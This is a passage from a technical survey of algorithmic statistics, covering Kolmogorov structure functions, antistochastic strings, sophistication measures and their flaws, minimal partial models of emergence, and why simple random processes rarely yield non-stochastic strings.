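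One of these pieces contains x. Its index takes about i − k bits, so the piece is a model with complexity i − k and at most 2^j members. The two-part description of x through this piece is k bits shorter than the one through A, and the piece fits x at least as well as A does. These statements hold at logarithmic precision.

In the example with y, the argument lets us replace the 1,010-bit model with one of about 326 bits, and specifying the position of x within the model still takes 500 bits. The total is 826 bits, which is K(x). We can also construct such a model directly by cutting the list of strings with 250 ones into 2^306 pieces and taking the piece that contains x.

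The theorem makes no assumption about where x came from. Vereshchagin and Vitányi hold that a fair coin is a poor explanation of a long run of heads, even if a fair coin produced the run. In their view, the aim should be to find the model in the permitted class that fits the data best, whether or not the class contains the "true" model. Minimising the two-part length achieves this at every complexity limit. The guarantee also holds for each individual string, whereas classical guarantees usually hold only with high probability over the data the source might have produced.

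The converse is weaker, because a best-fitting model need not have a short description, as in the earlier example of the set of all n-bit strings with one string missing. At complexities where the curve falls by more than one bit per added bit of model complexity, such as a = 200 for the stepped string, every best-fitting model also has nearly the shortest two-part description.

### A string for every curve

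Coin tosses can easily produce the random and half-zero strings, but they almost never produce a stepped or antistochastic string. *Some properties of antistochastic strings* (Milovanov, 2014) proves that an antistochastic string exists with a short counting argument. For the string in the table, the argument uses all sets with complexity below 400 and at most 2^600 members. There are fewer than 2^400 such sets, so together they contain fewer than 2^1,000 strings, and at least one string of 1,000 bits is in none of them. Let x be the first such string in alphabetical order.

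The complexity of x is about 400 bits. It can't be much lower, since {x} would then be one of the sets that x was chosen to avoid. It can't be much higher, because a program given the number of these sets, which takes at most 400 bits to write down, can search until it has found them all and then pick out x.

The slope rule determines the rest of the curve. Suppose x had a model of 300 bits with only 2^650 members, instead of the 2^700 on the curve. Cutting this model into 2^50 pieces would give a model of about 350 bits with 2^600 members, but no such set contains x. So the curve can't be noticeably below h = 1,000 − a before a = 400.

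Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that nearly every other shape is possible too. If a curve starts at n or below, obeys the slope rule and reaches zero at some complexity k no greater than n, then some string of length about n and complexity about k has approximately that curve. The error depends on log n and on the number of bits needed to describe the curve. The numbers 1,000, 500 and 200 are enough to describe the stepped string's curve, so its error is small. A curve with a thousand irregular corners takes many more bits to describe, so the theorem might guarantee very little about it.

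The general proof also chooses x by avoiding sets. Suppose the curve should have height t_i at complexity i. For every i up to k, we rule out every string that belongs to a set with complexity at most i and at most 2^(t_i) members. This excludes about 2^(i+t_i) strings at each level, which is at most about 2^n because i + t_i never increases. If we lower the size limits slightly to allow for the number of levels, some n-bit string remains. We take x to be the first such string, and its curve is at least as high as required.

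The proof must then show that the curve is no higher by finding a model of the right size at each level i. A program starts with the first 2^(t_i) strings of length n as its candidate model. It searches for the excluded sets and crosses out their members. Whenever it has crossed out every string in the candidate, it takes the first 2^(t_i) remaining strings as the next candidate. The final candidate contains x because x is the first string that is never crossed out.

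Vereshchagin and Shen show that the program replaces its candidate only about 2^i times. Some replacements occur when a set of complexity at most i appears, and there are only about 2^i such sets. Every other replacement requires sets of higher complexity to cross out all 2^(t_i) strings in a candidate. Those sets contain only about 2^(i+t_i) strings in total, so they can cause only about 2^i replacements. The final candidate's position in the sequence of candidates therefore takes about i bits to specify, and the candidate is a model of x with the required complexity.

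So a string's complexity and length barely constrain how it divides into model and noise. The minimal sufficient statistic of a 1,000-bit string with K(x) = 500 could have any complexity from almost zero to 500 bits.

### Recovering an antistochastic string from any part

Milovanov proves that a program can restore an antistochastic string x from any K(x) of its bits, given a logarithmic amount of additional information. For the string in the table, any 400 of its 1,000 bits are enough. The half-zero string lacks this property, because erasing its first half leaves only zeros, which don't help recover the erased bits.

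The proof is short if the surviving bits are the first 400. Let A be the set of all 1,000-bit strings that begin with these bits. It has 2^600 members, and its complexity is at most about 400. Since x is antistochastic, no noticeably simpler model of x can be this small, so K(A) is about 400. A is easy to compute from x, and K(x) is also about 400. The chain rule then implies that K(x|A) is close to zero, so the first 400 bits contain nearly all the information in x.

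This argument works for any 400 positions that are easy to describe. A typical choice of 400 positions out of 1,000 takes more than 900 bits to specify, so A could be much more complex than x. Milovanov's theorem also covers this case, with a longer proof that again uses the fact that a string with many models of one kind must have a better one. Any model with at most 2^600 members is enough to recover the string, even if its members don't share particular bits.

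*Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) calls this property holographic. It explains that an observer limited to models of fewer than 400 bits can do no better than record some of the string's raw bits, as if the string were random. The string does contain a regularity, since its complexity is only 400 bits, but no model of fewer than 400 bits captures any part of it.

### Maximum likelihood and minimum description length

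Maximum likelihood selects the model that makes the data most probable. If each model is a finite set A containing x, and all its members are equally probable, x has probability 1/|A|, so maximum likelihood selects the smallest set. Without a limit on complexity, this is always {x}, the most extreme form of overfitting. With a limit a, it is the set whose size defines h_x(a), and by the theorem this set fits x as well as any model at that level.

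The minimum description length (MDL) principle minimises K(A) + log|A| instead. The slope rule implies that, under the same complexity limit, the two methods achieve the same total length up to a logarithmic term, though not always with the same model. For a random string of 1,000 bits and a limit of 500, maximum likelihood selects a set with about 2^500 members. The set of all 1,000-bit strings gives an equally short total description, so MDL allows it too. Neither criterion alone identifies the minimal sufficient statistic, because the total length is nearly constant once the curve meets the sufficiency line. To find it, we also have to choose the simplest of the models with nearly the shortest total length.

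Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe an idealised version of MDL that runs all programs up to the permitted length in parallel and keeps the model that so far gives the shortest two-part description of x. This choice improves occasionally and eventually stops changing, but nobody can tell when it has stopped. Still, at every stage, the known length of the current description is an upper bound on the sum of K(x) and the randomness deficiency of x in the current model.

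Minimising the randomness deficiency directly would require estimates of K(x|A), which may change long after the program has found the model. The method might drop a model and later return to it, and it would never bound how badly the current model fits. Vereshchagin and Shen compare the situation to scientists with competing explanations of the same data. Each scientist can show how long their two-part description is but cannot prove that the data are typical of their model.

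The second part must have its full length log|A|, even if a shorter description of x within A exists. Minimising K(A) + K(x|A) instead would give the greatest compression, but for a record of n zeros, with n known, that sum is about the same for a fair coin as for a coin that always lands on zero, since a short program prints the zeros under either hypothesis. The usual code for the record uses n bits under the fair coin and none under the other, so log|A|, or its equivalent for distributions, clearly favours the second hypothesis.

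The structure function also measures how well a string can be predicted. A prediction strategy assigns a probability to each possible next bit and loses log 1/p bits when the bit that occurs had probability p. Any model A of x gives a strategy in which the probability of a one is the fraction of the members of A matching the bits so far that continue with a one. Its total loss on x is log|A|. Conversely, at most 2^m strings of a given length can have a total loss of m or less under a given strategy, and these strings form a model. The least possible loss for a strategy of complexity at most a is therefore h_x(a), up to logarithmic errors. On the antistochastic string, the best strategy with a complexity of 300 bits loses about 700 bits, no less than on a random string.

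These results do not automatically apply to the model classes that statisticians normally use. Statisticians allow a coin's bias to be a real number that no program computes, but the algorithmic theory excludes such numbers. Yet even a moderate complexity limit allows models that perform far more elaborate computations than those in a standard statistical family. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call their theorems "pristine truths that hold in a platonic world" and suggest using them as a guide to results about more conventional classes.

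### When the description of the data changes

A property of an object should not depend on how the object is written down. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the structure function does not change much when strings are recoded by a computable one-to-one mapping f of the set of all strings onto itself. The mapping turns each model of x into an equally large model of f(x), and the model's complexity changes by at most about K(f). For example, reversing the order of the bits or exchanging zeros and ones makes almost no difference.

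Osamu Watanabe suggested replacing x by its shortest program, a recoding that does change the curve. A shortest program is incompressible, so its curve is that of a random string of K(x) bits, whatever the curve of x was. For the stepped string, the 200 bits of model disappear and all 500 bits become noise. The original curve returns if we allow only models that consist entirely of shortest programs.

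Replacing a string x with its shortest program loses or adds hardly any information, because we can compute x from the program, and the program from x and K(x). No algorithm can do this replacement for all strings, and many strings are not the shortest program for anything. Still, an observer given x and another given its shortest program have practically the same information, and they could disagree completely about how much of it is structure. The data determine the structure function only after we decide which recodings should leave it unchanged.

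### Comparison with Shannon's rate-distortion curve

Shannon's theory has a similar curve for lossy compression. The rate-distortion function of a random source gives the fewest bits per message that let a receiver reconstruct the messages with a given average distortion. To compare it with h_x, suppose the sender names a set containing the message, and the distortion is the logarithm of the set's size.

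Suppose the message is 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, which has an entropy of 1,000 bits. A set with 2^d members leaves at most d bits of uncertainty, so the sender needs at least 1,000 − d bits on average. The sender can achieve this minimum by dividing the list of all messages into equal blocks of 2^d. Shannon's curve is therefore the same straight line as the structure function of the random string. All four strings in the table are possible outcomes of these tosses, but each has a probability of 2^−1,000 and hardly affects the average, so the differences between their structure functions do not appear in Shannon's curve.

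Averaging also rules out sudden drops in a rate-distortion curve. A sender can use one code for some messages and another for the rest to achieve any average between the two, so the curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points. A structure function describes a single string, so there is nothing to average over and its curve can rise above such a line. The stepped string's curve has height 1,000 at the start and 300 at a = 200. Halfway between them its height is 900, while the straight line's is 650.

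Vereshchagin and Vitányi illustrate lossy compression of a single object with a picture of rain. If the channel is too narrow for the whole picture, the sender can send only the fact that it shows rain, and the receiver can place the drops at random. The new picture is as good as the original for this purpose if the original was a typical member of the set of rain pictures. When the set's description is limited to a bits, β_x(a) measures how far the original is from being typical of the best available set, and so how easily someone could tell the two pictures apart.

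### What can be computed

An algorithm can approximate h_x(a) from above by running all programs of up to a bits and recording the smallest set found so far that contains x. No algorithm computes it exactly, for the same reason that none computes K. If one did, it could be used to find the first string with h_x(a) > 0 from a alone, but that string has a complexity of at least about a.

K(x) gives the position of the sufficiency line, but not the point where the curve first meets it. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that no algorithm given x and K(x) can locate this point for all strings, even to within n/(10 log n) bits. For strings of a million bits, that margin would be about 5,000 bits. Andrei Muchnik showed that an algorithm that is also given the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic can compute the whole curve to logarithmic precision.

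The fit β_x(a) is harder to approximate than h_x(a), because no algorithm can approach it steadily from above or below, even with a large margin of error. The search for smaller models still leads to one that fits about as well as possible, but the observer never learns how good the fit is. Vereshchagin and Vitányi find this acceptable because the goal is to find the best model rather than to measure its quality. For numerical work, *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (2025) replaces K(A) with a computable measure of complexity, and each choice of measure gives a different curve.

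## How much structure an object has, and at how many levels

A structure function is a curve, but a single number for the amount of structure in an object would often be more convenient. K(x) cannot be that number, because it is highest for random strings, and a medium value does not imply structure. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans point out in *The problem of Sophistication* that the television broadcasts people like to watch, with landscapes, faces and plot twists, have medium complexity, but so does noise with more dark pixels than light ones.

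### Sophistication

Koppel coined the word "sophistication" in the 1980s for a measure based on compressing and predicting infinite sequences. Vitányi adapted it to finite strings, using total functions as models. If we tolerate c wasted bits, the definition is

soph_c(x) = the least K(f) among total functions f with f(d) = x and K(f) + |d| ≤ K(x) + c,

where |d| is the length of the input d. At logarithmic precision, this is the smallest a at which the structure function comes within c bits of the sufficiency line. Vitányi's own tolerance is a fixed constant.

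Random strings have a sophistication near zero, because the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, has a program of fixed length, and a random string is about as short as any description of it. Constant strings also have low sophistication, because they have short descriptions. A program can always ignore its input and print x, so the sophistication of x is at most about K(x), which for a run of a million zeros is only about 20 bits plus a constant.

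Other strings have very high sophistication. Vitányi proves that for every n, some string of n bits has a sophistication of at least n − log n − 2 log log n, up to a constant. For a million bits, this bound is only about 30 bits less than the string's length, ignoring the constant. For the four 1,000-bit strings whose curves we compared earlier, the sophistication is the number of model bits in the table.

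*Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) describes sophistication as a measure of how important rules are in a sequence, but notes that it grows without limit, like log n, even in rather simple situations. For example, the model for a record of biased coin tosses has to state the number of heads, which takes more bits to write down when the record is longer. The sophistication therefore rises slowly with the number of tosses, even though the coin's bias stays the same.

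### The choice of tolerance

The definition requires a value for c, and a small change in that value can greatly change the result. Consider a string of a million bits with K(x) = 500,000. Suppose its curve starts 500 bits above the sufficiency line, runs parallel to the line until a = 300,000, and then drops onto it. The curve obeys the slope rule and takes only a few numbers to describe, so a string with approximately this curve exists. Its sophistication is 300,000 with a tolerance of 400 bits, but close to zero with a tolerance of 600, because a very simple model is already within 600 bits of the line.

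Neither answer is obviously wrong. The complex model captures a regularity that the simple one misses, but it uses 300,000 bits to shorten the total description by 0.1%. A very small tolerance doesn't help, because curves that run a few bits above the line then cause the same problem. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) shows that sophistication is unstable under logarithmic and even constant changes in tolerance.

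Antunes and Lance Fortnow had proposed a repair called coarse sophistication, which turns the tolerance into a penalty. Each model pays for its own complexity and also for every bit that its two-part description wastes, and the coarse sophistication of x is the lowest total:

csoph(x) = the least value of a + (a + h_x(a) − K(x)) over all a.

This is the version for finite sets, at logarithmic precision. For the million-bit string, the simple model has a penalty of 500 bits and almost no complexity, while the complex model's total is 300,000 bits, so the coarse sophistication is about 500. The definition has no cut-off that a model could narrowly meet or miss, so if every point of the curve moves by a few bits, the minimum moves by at most a small multiple of that amount.

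The coarse sophistication of an n-bit string x is never much above n/2. The set of all n-bit strings takes very few bits to describe, but describing x through it uses n − K(x) more bits than necessary. The set {x} takes K(x) bits to describe and adds no excess. The smaller of n − K(x) and K(x) is at most n/2. An antistochastic string with K(x) = n/2 reaches the maximum.

Coarse sophistication gives a stable number, but the model that achieves it depends on how heavily wasted bits are weighted against model complexity, and someone has to choose that weight. For an antistochastic string x of 1,000 bits with K(x) = 600, the set {x} scores 600, all of it model complexity, while the set of all 1,000-bit strings scores only 400, all of it wasted bits. The coarse sophistication is therefore 400, and the model that achieves it contains nothing about x except its length. If each wasted bit counted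 double, the set of all strings would score 800, and {x} would achieve the minimum instead.

Coarse sophistication is also hard to estimate. Bauwens defines a related quantity, m-sophistication, which, up to small terms, lies between coarse sophistication and sophistication. He shows that no algorithm can steadily approach either m-sophistication or coarse sophistication from above or from below, even with a very large margin of error, whereas an algorithm can approach K from above.

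### Effective complexity

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd arrived at a similar measure using ensembles instead of functions. Their measure, effective complexity, is the complexity of the simplest ensemble that is sufficient for x. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, Bédard and Bergeron (2022) consider it essentially the same idea as sophistication, because Vitányi's comparison of sets, distributions and functions implies that the two values differ by at most a logarithmic term.

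Gell-Mann and Lloyd wanted to measure the complexity of a physical system. A string of measurements also depends on the level of detail, the coding convention and what the observer already knows, so they wanted to discard these sources of arbitrariness. Bédard and Bergeron prefer to keep them. In their view, the string is always an objective record of some real process, though possibly not the one the scientist intended to record. If a dishonest scientist makes up the bits, a good model of the string will describe what was going on in the scientist's brain.

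This position makes the theory cleaner by limiting it to the string. But the theory then does not guarantee that two laboratories measuring the same gas with different instruments will find the same structure. People who ask whether temperature or species are objective usually want that kind of agreement too.

### Three faults in the definition of sophistication

*Two problems for sophistication*, a 2015 conference paper by Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans, argues that many existing proposals for measuring sophistication are unsound and that it may be impossible to quantify objectively. The paper uses "sophistication" as an umbrella term that also covers effective complexity, minimal sufficient statistics and the structure function. Bloem and colleagues say that any such measure should clearly measure structural information, have no upper limit, be able to fall arbitrarily far below K(x), and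 depend little on the choice of universal machine. They find three ways in which the proposals fail.

**Inefficient indices.** A universal machine reads a program made up of the index of a Turing machine followed by an input for that machine. Some definitions measure the structure of a string x by the length of the index. One of them is facticity, which Adriaans proposed in *Facticity as the amount of self-descriptive information in a data set* (2012). In that paper, the index captures the regular part of x and the input describes the irregular part.

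The objection relies on the fact that a universal machine need not index other machines efficiently. Bloem and colleagues describe one that must read 2^i zeros before simulating machine number i. A fairly simple machine, which normally takes 400 bits to describe, would then need an index too long to store in the observable universe. K hardly changes, because a program can start by calling an efficient universal machine and do everything else inside it. But if the definition of sophistication allows this, the index is always that of the efficient universal machine, so every string has the same sophistication. If the definition excludes universal machines, sophistication depends on how inefficient the indexing is.

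This objection does not apply to the finite-set definition. K(A) is the length of the shortest program that prints A by any method, so changing the language changes K(A) by at most a constant.

A model underfits when it leaves too much of the structure in the part reserved for noise. The universal machine is the extreme case, and Vitányi excluded it by allowing only functions that halt on every input. Bloem and colleagues reply that a time limit gets around this rule. Their function U_A runs any program p on the universal machine but stops after Ackermann(p) steps. The Ackermann function is computable and grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height, so the limit interrupts only programs with extremely long running times. U_A halts on every input, has a fixed size, and reproduces x from its shortest program for practically every string anyone would call normal.

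U_A is therefore a very good and very simple model of all these strings. Bloem and colleagues show that, for some universal machines, U_A always determines the sophistication of a normal string. With those machines, the dialogue, landscapes and plot twists of a broadcast all count as noise.

The finite-set definition has the same problem. If x has complexity k, its model can be the set of all outputs that programs of up to k bits print within the time limit. A short program that contains the number k can run all of these programs and print the complete list, so the set satisfies the rule that Gács and colleagues introduced to exclude the set of all strings of complexity at most k. The set has fewer than 2^(k+1) members, so the two-part description takes k bits plus a logarithmic term. For K(x) = 500,000, the model part takes about 20 bits plus a constant.

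At logarithmic precision, this set is therefore a sufficient statistic for every string whose shortest program halts within the time limit, in any programming language. A string can have high sophistication only if all its shortest programs run longer than that limit. The stepped and antistochastic strings must be of this kind.

Vitányi defended the split on the grounds that sets, distributions and total functions agree. The clocked machine also weakens this defence, because it has a counterpart in all three classes. They would therefore agree on normal strings even if none of them captured the structure that interests us.

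The model {x} is the extreme case of overfitting. It is always sufficient, but usually a simpler model is sufficient too and determines the sophistication. Bloem and colleagues show that some universal machines add an arbitrarily large constant to the complexity of every model except {x}. For example, a language could require a 1,000-bit password at the start of any program that prints a set of two or more strings, and no password for other programs. The language is still universal, so K(x) changes by at most a constant. But if the tolerance for sufficiency is a constant below 1,000 bits, {x} is the only sufficient model, and the sophistication of every string rises to K(x).

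The finite-set definition is open to this objection if the tolerance is constant. Most theorems in the field use a tolerance that grows like log n, which eventually exceeds any fixed penalty, but the strings may have to be extremely long. With a tolerance of 10 log n, a string would need more than 2^100 bits before the tolerance could absorb the password.

A better reply is that nobody would choose such a language. A realistic change of language might shift model complexities by a few hundred bits. That is unimportant for the stepped string's curve if we scale it up to a million bits, but it matters for the million-bit string whose curve runs 500 bits above the line. With a tolerance of 400, a shift of 200 bits in the right direction brings the simple model within tolerance, and the sophistication falls from 300,000 to almost zero. The tolerance problem and the dependence on language both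 arise because a cut-off turns a small change in total length into a large change in how that length is divided.

Coarse sophistication has no cut-off, so it largely avoids overfitting. Shifting the complexities by a constant changes it by only a small multiple of that constant. It still underfits, because the coarse sophistication of every normal string is at most logarithmic. This bound holds because the clocked set takes only a logarithmic number of bits to describe, and the two-part description using it exceeds the string's shortest description by only a logarithmic number of bits.

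Underfitting therefore seems to be the most serious of the three faults. We could forbid U_A, but any other fast-growing computable clock would cause the same problem, so it is hard to see what a general rule should forbid. We could instead admit only models of a particular kind, such as sets of strings with a given number of ones. That rules out clocked universal machines and makes the results informative again, but they then depend on a class the observer chose. The relation between model and data that Gács and colleagues called absolute therefore holds only within a language and a class of models that the data do not determine.

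Bloem and colleagues think that trying to separate structural from incidental information unambiguously is a lost cause. They say their general arguments for this are informal and that they would be happy to be proved wrong.

### Reading each drop as a level

Sophistication and coarse sophistication each select one point on the curve. Bédard and Bergeron use the whole curve to define emergence, in which a large system shows properties that its parts lack. They start from Dennett's idea, which the philosopher of physics David Wallace also adopted, that a pattern is real if theories that include it are more useful. Temperature, for example, does not appear in the basic laws of microphysics, but a description of a large system without it would miss something fundamental. They look for such patterns where a structure function drops sharply.

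To decide what counts as a drop, they raise the complexity limit one bit at a time and keep track of one model of x. They replace this model only when the smallest model within the new limit shortens the two-part description by more than a threshold. Otherwise, they refine it by adding bits of x's position to its description, just as we cut sets into pieces to derive the slope rule. The threshold is the complexity of the number h_x(a) given a, plus a term of order log log n, and is at most of order log n. The models they adopt this way are the *minimal partial models* of x, and emergence means that data has several of them. The definition, read literally, also counts the model at the lowest limit, which is normally the set of all n-bit strings, but they discuss the models that appear at drops.

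For example, suppose a string x of 1,000 bits has K(x) = 700 and a curve with two drops. The curve falls from 900 to 700 at a = 100, and from 500 to 400 at a = 300, where it reaches the sufficiency line. The first model, S₁, has a complexity of 100 bits, and the second, S₂, has a complexity of 300 bits. Strings with many drops exist, because nearly every curve that obeys the slope rule belongs to some string.

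Bédard and Bergeron prove three theorems about these models, all at logarithmic precision. The first is that x determines each model, so K(S_i|x) is near zero. Given x, the complexity of S_i and the logarithm of its size, a program can run in parallel all programs whose length equals that complexity, until one prints a set that contains x and is within the given size.

This helps with the data test, but observers agree partly because of a convention. When several sets do equally well, the definition selects the one whose program halts first. Two observers using the same language will therefore find the same set, but a different program might halt first in another language.

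By the second theorem, the height of each drop is the amount by which the new model reduces the randomness deficiency, and so improves the fit. In the example, x has a deficiency of 300 bits in the set of all 1,000-bit strings, 100 bits in S₁ and none in S₂. The drops are therefore 200 and 100 bits high, and they add up to the 300 bits by which x can be compressed. Bédard and Bergeron say that each model "understands" as many bits of x as the height of its drop.

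By the third theorem, a later model S_j contains most of the information in an earlier model S_i. The number of missing bits is at most the difference in complexity between S_i and the model before it. This bound shrinks to a logarithmic term if the curve falls by more than the threshold within a single bit of complexity. That happens in the example, so a short program can compute S₁ from S₂. The general bound alone would allow all of S₁'s roughly 100 bits to be missing. The proof relies on a link between the curve and the running times of programs for x, and the shared information is about which programs halt.

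The sets need not be nested. In physics, a coarse-graining usually divides all the states of a system into cells, and each coarse cell consists of whole fine cells. A minimal partial model is a set chosen for one string, with no corresponding sets for other strings, and S₂ may contain strings that S₁ lacks. S₂ can't contain too many such strings, however. S₁ is easy to compute from S₂, so the strings common to both form a model hardly more complex than S₂. If this model were much smaller than S₂, the curve would drop again just after S₂. Bédard and Bergeron call the move from one such model to another a regraining, and treat ordinary coarse-graining as a special case.

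The threshold is also a tolerance, so the number of levels can depend on small differences. For the million-bit string with the 500-bit gap, the late drop exceeds a threshold of a few times log n and counts as a separate level, whereas coarse sophistication ignores it. A drop of 100,000 bits, however, would remain a drop under any reasonable threshold or change of language, so the large features of the curve are more robust than sophistication in this respect.

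### A gas on a grid

The main worked example is a simulated gas. N particles move on a square grid with L sites on each side. In each time step, a particle moves one site left, right, up or down. It reverses direction at a wall and passes through other particles. A pseudorandom number generator chooses the initial positions and directions. The observer records only the particles' positions for T steps. For each site, the observer writes a one for every particle there, followed by a zero.

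Let L = 100, N = 1,000 and T = 10,000. Recording each step takes 10,000 zeros and 1,000 ones, so the record x has 110 million bits. One model of x is the set of all histories that the rules allow for these values of L, N and T. Describing this set takes about 31 bits for the three numbers, plus a fixed number of bits for the rules. The initial state determines the rest of the history, and there are about 2^6,800 possible initial states, so specifying the position of x in the set takes at most about 6,800 bits.

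Bédard and Bergeron call the position of x in a model the model's boundary conditions. Here the position specifies the particles' starting points and directions of motion. What counts as a boundary condition depends on the model. We could use a simpler model that gives only the number of binary digits of T, which is 14, and let the position of x specify the exact duration. If T has no pattern, this moves 14 bits from the model into the position without shortening the total description, so the two models belong to the same level. If T does have a pattern, including that pattern in the model shortens the total description.

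A short program generated the initial state from a seed, so the state is not really random. If the seed has 64 bits, a model that includes the generator reduces the number of bits needed to give the position of x from 6,800 to 64. The seed may have an explanation too. For example, a long seed typed by a programmer might reflect which keys the programmer prefers. Bédard and Bergeron expect each of these explanations to appear as another drop in the curve, but they point out that the curve is a conjecture, since no algorithm computes a structure function.

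### Whether physical data would show several drops

Under their strict definition, the gas probably does not have these levels. The rules of motion and the generator both have fixed lengths. The models differ greatly in how many bits they leave for the position of x, but for long records their complexities are all constants plus logarithmic terms, and the theorems about minimal partial models hold only up to terms of that size. At this precision, the drops merge with the left edge of the graph, and the curve starts near the sufficiency line and follows it down, like the curve of the half-zero string.

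Even a more precise theory would still have trouble showing the few hundred bits for the rules of the gas as a real difference in complexity, because of the clocked universal machine. An ordinary computer can run the simulation quickly, so the short program that generates x finishes long before the clock stops it. The set of everything that programs of up to K(x) bits print before the clock stops them is therefore a model of x, and its two-part description exceeds K(x) by only a constant and a logarithmic term. Once the complexity limit is high enough to allow this model, the curve is too close to the line to drop substantially afterwards.

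The rules of the gas and the generator can therefore produce drops only if their models are simpler than the clocked machine. That depends on whether the language describes gases or universal machines more briefly, so the number of levels in the example depends as much on the language as on the gas.

Bédard and Bergeron also apply their definition to thermodynamics. Consider an isolated system whose energy and other conserved quantities confine it to one region of its state space. The ergodic hypothesis, a standard assumption of statistical mechanics, holds that over a long time the system visits all parts of this region equally. If someone records the state N times, at long enough intervals and with limited precision, the record should look like N random draws from the region F:

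K(x) = K(F) + N log|F|.

Here |F| is the number of states in F that the instrument can tell apart. The equation means that the thermodynamic description is an algorithmic sufficient statistic for the record. If the hypothesis fails, the record contains further structure that a better model could capture.

The necessary length of the intervals depends on how chaotic the system is. In a chaotic system, small differences between initial states grow exponentially. Suppose that each measurement gives 10 bits and that the uncertainty grows by 3 bits from one measurement to the next. To calculate 1,000 measurements, we need to know the initial state to about 10 + 3 × 1,000 = 3,010 bits, far fewer than the 10,000 bits in the record. If the uncertainty grows by 12 bits per interval, the calculation needs 12,010 bits, which is more than the record itself, so the measurements look random even though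 exact laws produced them.

This account elegantly explains when a thermodynamic description leaves nothing out, but it does not yield several levels. With long intervals, the thermodynamic description is already sufficient, so no further drops can follow. With short intervals, the laws of motion give a shorter description than the region F does. But specifying F seems to require those laws, since they determine which quantities are conserved. The microscopic model would then be hardly more complex than the thermodynamic one, so the curve could not have two separate drops.

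Bédard and Bergeron acknowledge a related difficulty. The programs that produce models at late drops run for an unthinkably long time before they halt, and a universe 14 billion years old seems too young to have carried out such computations. They suggest that the initial conditions of the universe might have contained the necessary information, which raises the question of where it came from. They also mention that natural systems might have only relatively shallow models, in which case late drops would occur in specially constructed strings but hardly ever in measurements.

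## Whether the minimal model describes the object or the halting problem

Bédard and Bergeron suspected that late drops hardly ever occur in measurements. Theorems about what Kolmogorov called stochastic strings largely confirm this for data from simple random processes. The theorems also show that the complex minimal models of the exceptional strings contain information about the halting problem, that is, about which programs eventually stop, which no algorithm can decide for all programs.

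### Strings with no simple model that fits

At a Moscow seminar in 1981, Kolmogorov defined a string x as (α,β)-stochastic if it has a model of complexity at most α in which its randomness deficiency is at most β. A string is called simply "stochastic" if it has such a model with α and β of order log n. The random and half-zero strings from earlier are stochastic. The stepped string is not, because its deficiency is at least about 500 bits in every model of up to 150 bits.

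If α + β exceeds n by a few multiples of log n, every n-bit string is (α,β)-stochastic, because we can cut the list of all n-bit strings into 2^α blocks of about 2^β strings each. Naming the block that contains a string x takes α bits, and the deficiency of x in a block of that size is at most β.

Below this limit, some strings fail. An early proof shows that one exists whenever 2α + β is noticeably smaller than n. Like the existence proof for antistochastic strings, it takes the first n-bit string x outside a collection of sets, here all sets that have complexity at most α and at most 2^(α+β) members. K(x) is then at most about α, but every model of x with complexity at most α has more than 2^(α+β) members, so the deficiency of x in any such model is at least about β.

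This proof left a gap for α = β. Gács and colleagues observed that non-stochastic strings must stop existing at some value of α between n/3 and n/2. With antistochastic strings, this threshold can be shown to be n/2. If such a string has complexity slightly above α, its deficiency is about n − α in every model of complexity at most α. Vereshchagin and Shen use this to show that non-stochastic strings exist whenever α + β is noticeably below n. For example, some million-bit strings have a deficiency of at least 490,000 in every model of complexity at most 490,000 bits.

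### Why simple random processes do not produce them

If x has low complexity, {x} is a simple model of it, so x is stochastic. A non-stochastic string must therefore have high complexity. The usual way to produce a high-complexity string is to toss coins or run some other random experiment. But if the experiment's distribution P is simple, the result is almost always stochastic, because a string drawn from P has a deficiency above c in P with probability at most 2^−c.

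If a short program halts on every input, applying it to a stochastic string gives another stochastic string. Let F be the function the program computes, and let F(P) be the distribution of F(x) when x is drawn from P. F(P) is hardly more complex than P. Any test that finds F(x) atypical of F(P) also gives a test that finds x atypical of P, and randomness deficiency is the best possible test. So the deficiency of F(x) in F(P) exceeds that of x in P by at most K(F), up to a constant. For example, if a pair of strings is stochastic, so is each string in it.

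The condition that F halts on every input is essential. The shortest program for the stepped string is incompressible and therefore stochastic, yet the universal machine turns it into the stepped string. A function that runs forever on some inputs can thus create a non-stochastic string, but it rarely does so when its input is random. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that a randomised algorithm outputs n-bit strings that are not (α,α)-stochastic with a total probability of at most

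2^(−α + O(log n)),

up to a constant factor that depends on the algorithm.

In the proof, we choose the universal machine's program by coin tosses. Let m(x) be the probability that the machine prints x, which is about 2^−K(x). No randomised algorithm prints x much more often than this, because the coin tosses may begin with that algorithm's program. Let ω be the sum of m(x) over all n-bit strings. Given the first α binary digits of ω, we can run all programs in parallel and stop when the total probability found so far is within about 2^−α of ω. The probabilities found by then define a distribution P, whose complexity is about α.

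If at least half of m(x) has appeared by the time we stop, then log 1/P(x) is at most about K(x), which is at most K(x|P) + α, so the deficiency of x in P is at most about α. For other strings, more than half of m(x) is still missing. Since only about 2^−α is missing in total, these strings have a combined probability of at most about twice that. Bruno Bauwens noted that a refinement of this argument lowers the deficiency from α to a logarithmic term.

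For a million-bit string and α = 1,000, the bound would be 2^−800 even if the logarithmic term were as large as 10 log n. The constant factor can be ignored only for simple algorithms, because an algorithm with the stepped string written into its code prints that string every time.

Non-stochastic data could still exist in the world. The theorem covers only processes that a simple algorithm can imitate, and nobody can verify that a given model leaves nothing out. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that scientists may discover regularities in existing records of coin tosses, in which case the fair-coin model would no longer fit them.

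### A random parameter counts as noise

Suppose a process draws a parameter θ at random and then draws x at random from a set A_θ. For example, θ could be a random template and x a row of imperfect copies of it. Most people would call the template the structure in x and the copying errors the noise. These results imply that the minimal sufficient statistic separates structure from noise differently, which is awkward for a theory of abstraction.

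Let θ consist of i random bits, and suppose a short program that halts on every θ prints a set A_θ with 2^j members. If a simple computation recovers θ from a member x of A_θ, then K(x) is typically about i + j. Describing x through A_θ also takes i bits for the model and j bits for x's position in the set, so A_θ is a sufficient statistic.

Let U be the union of the sets A_θ for all 2^i values of θ. A program can print U by going through every value of θ, so K(U) is only of order log n. U has at most 2^(i+j) members, so the position of x in U takes at most i + j bits. U is therefore also a sufficient statistic, and it is much simpler than A_θ. In the description through U, the i bits of θ are part of the position of x, which the theory counts as noise.

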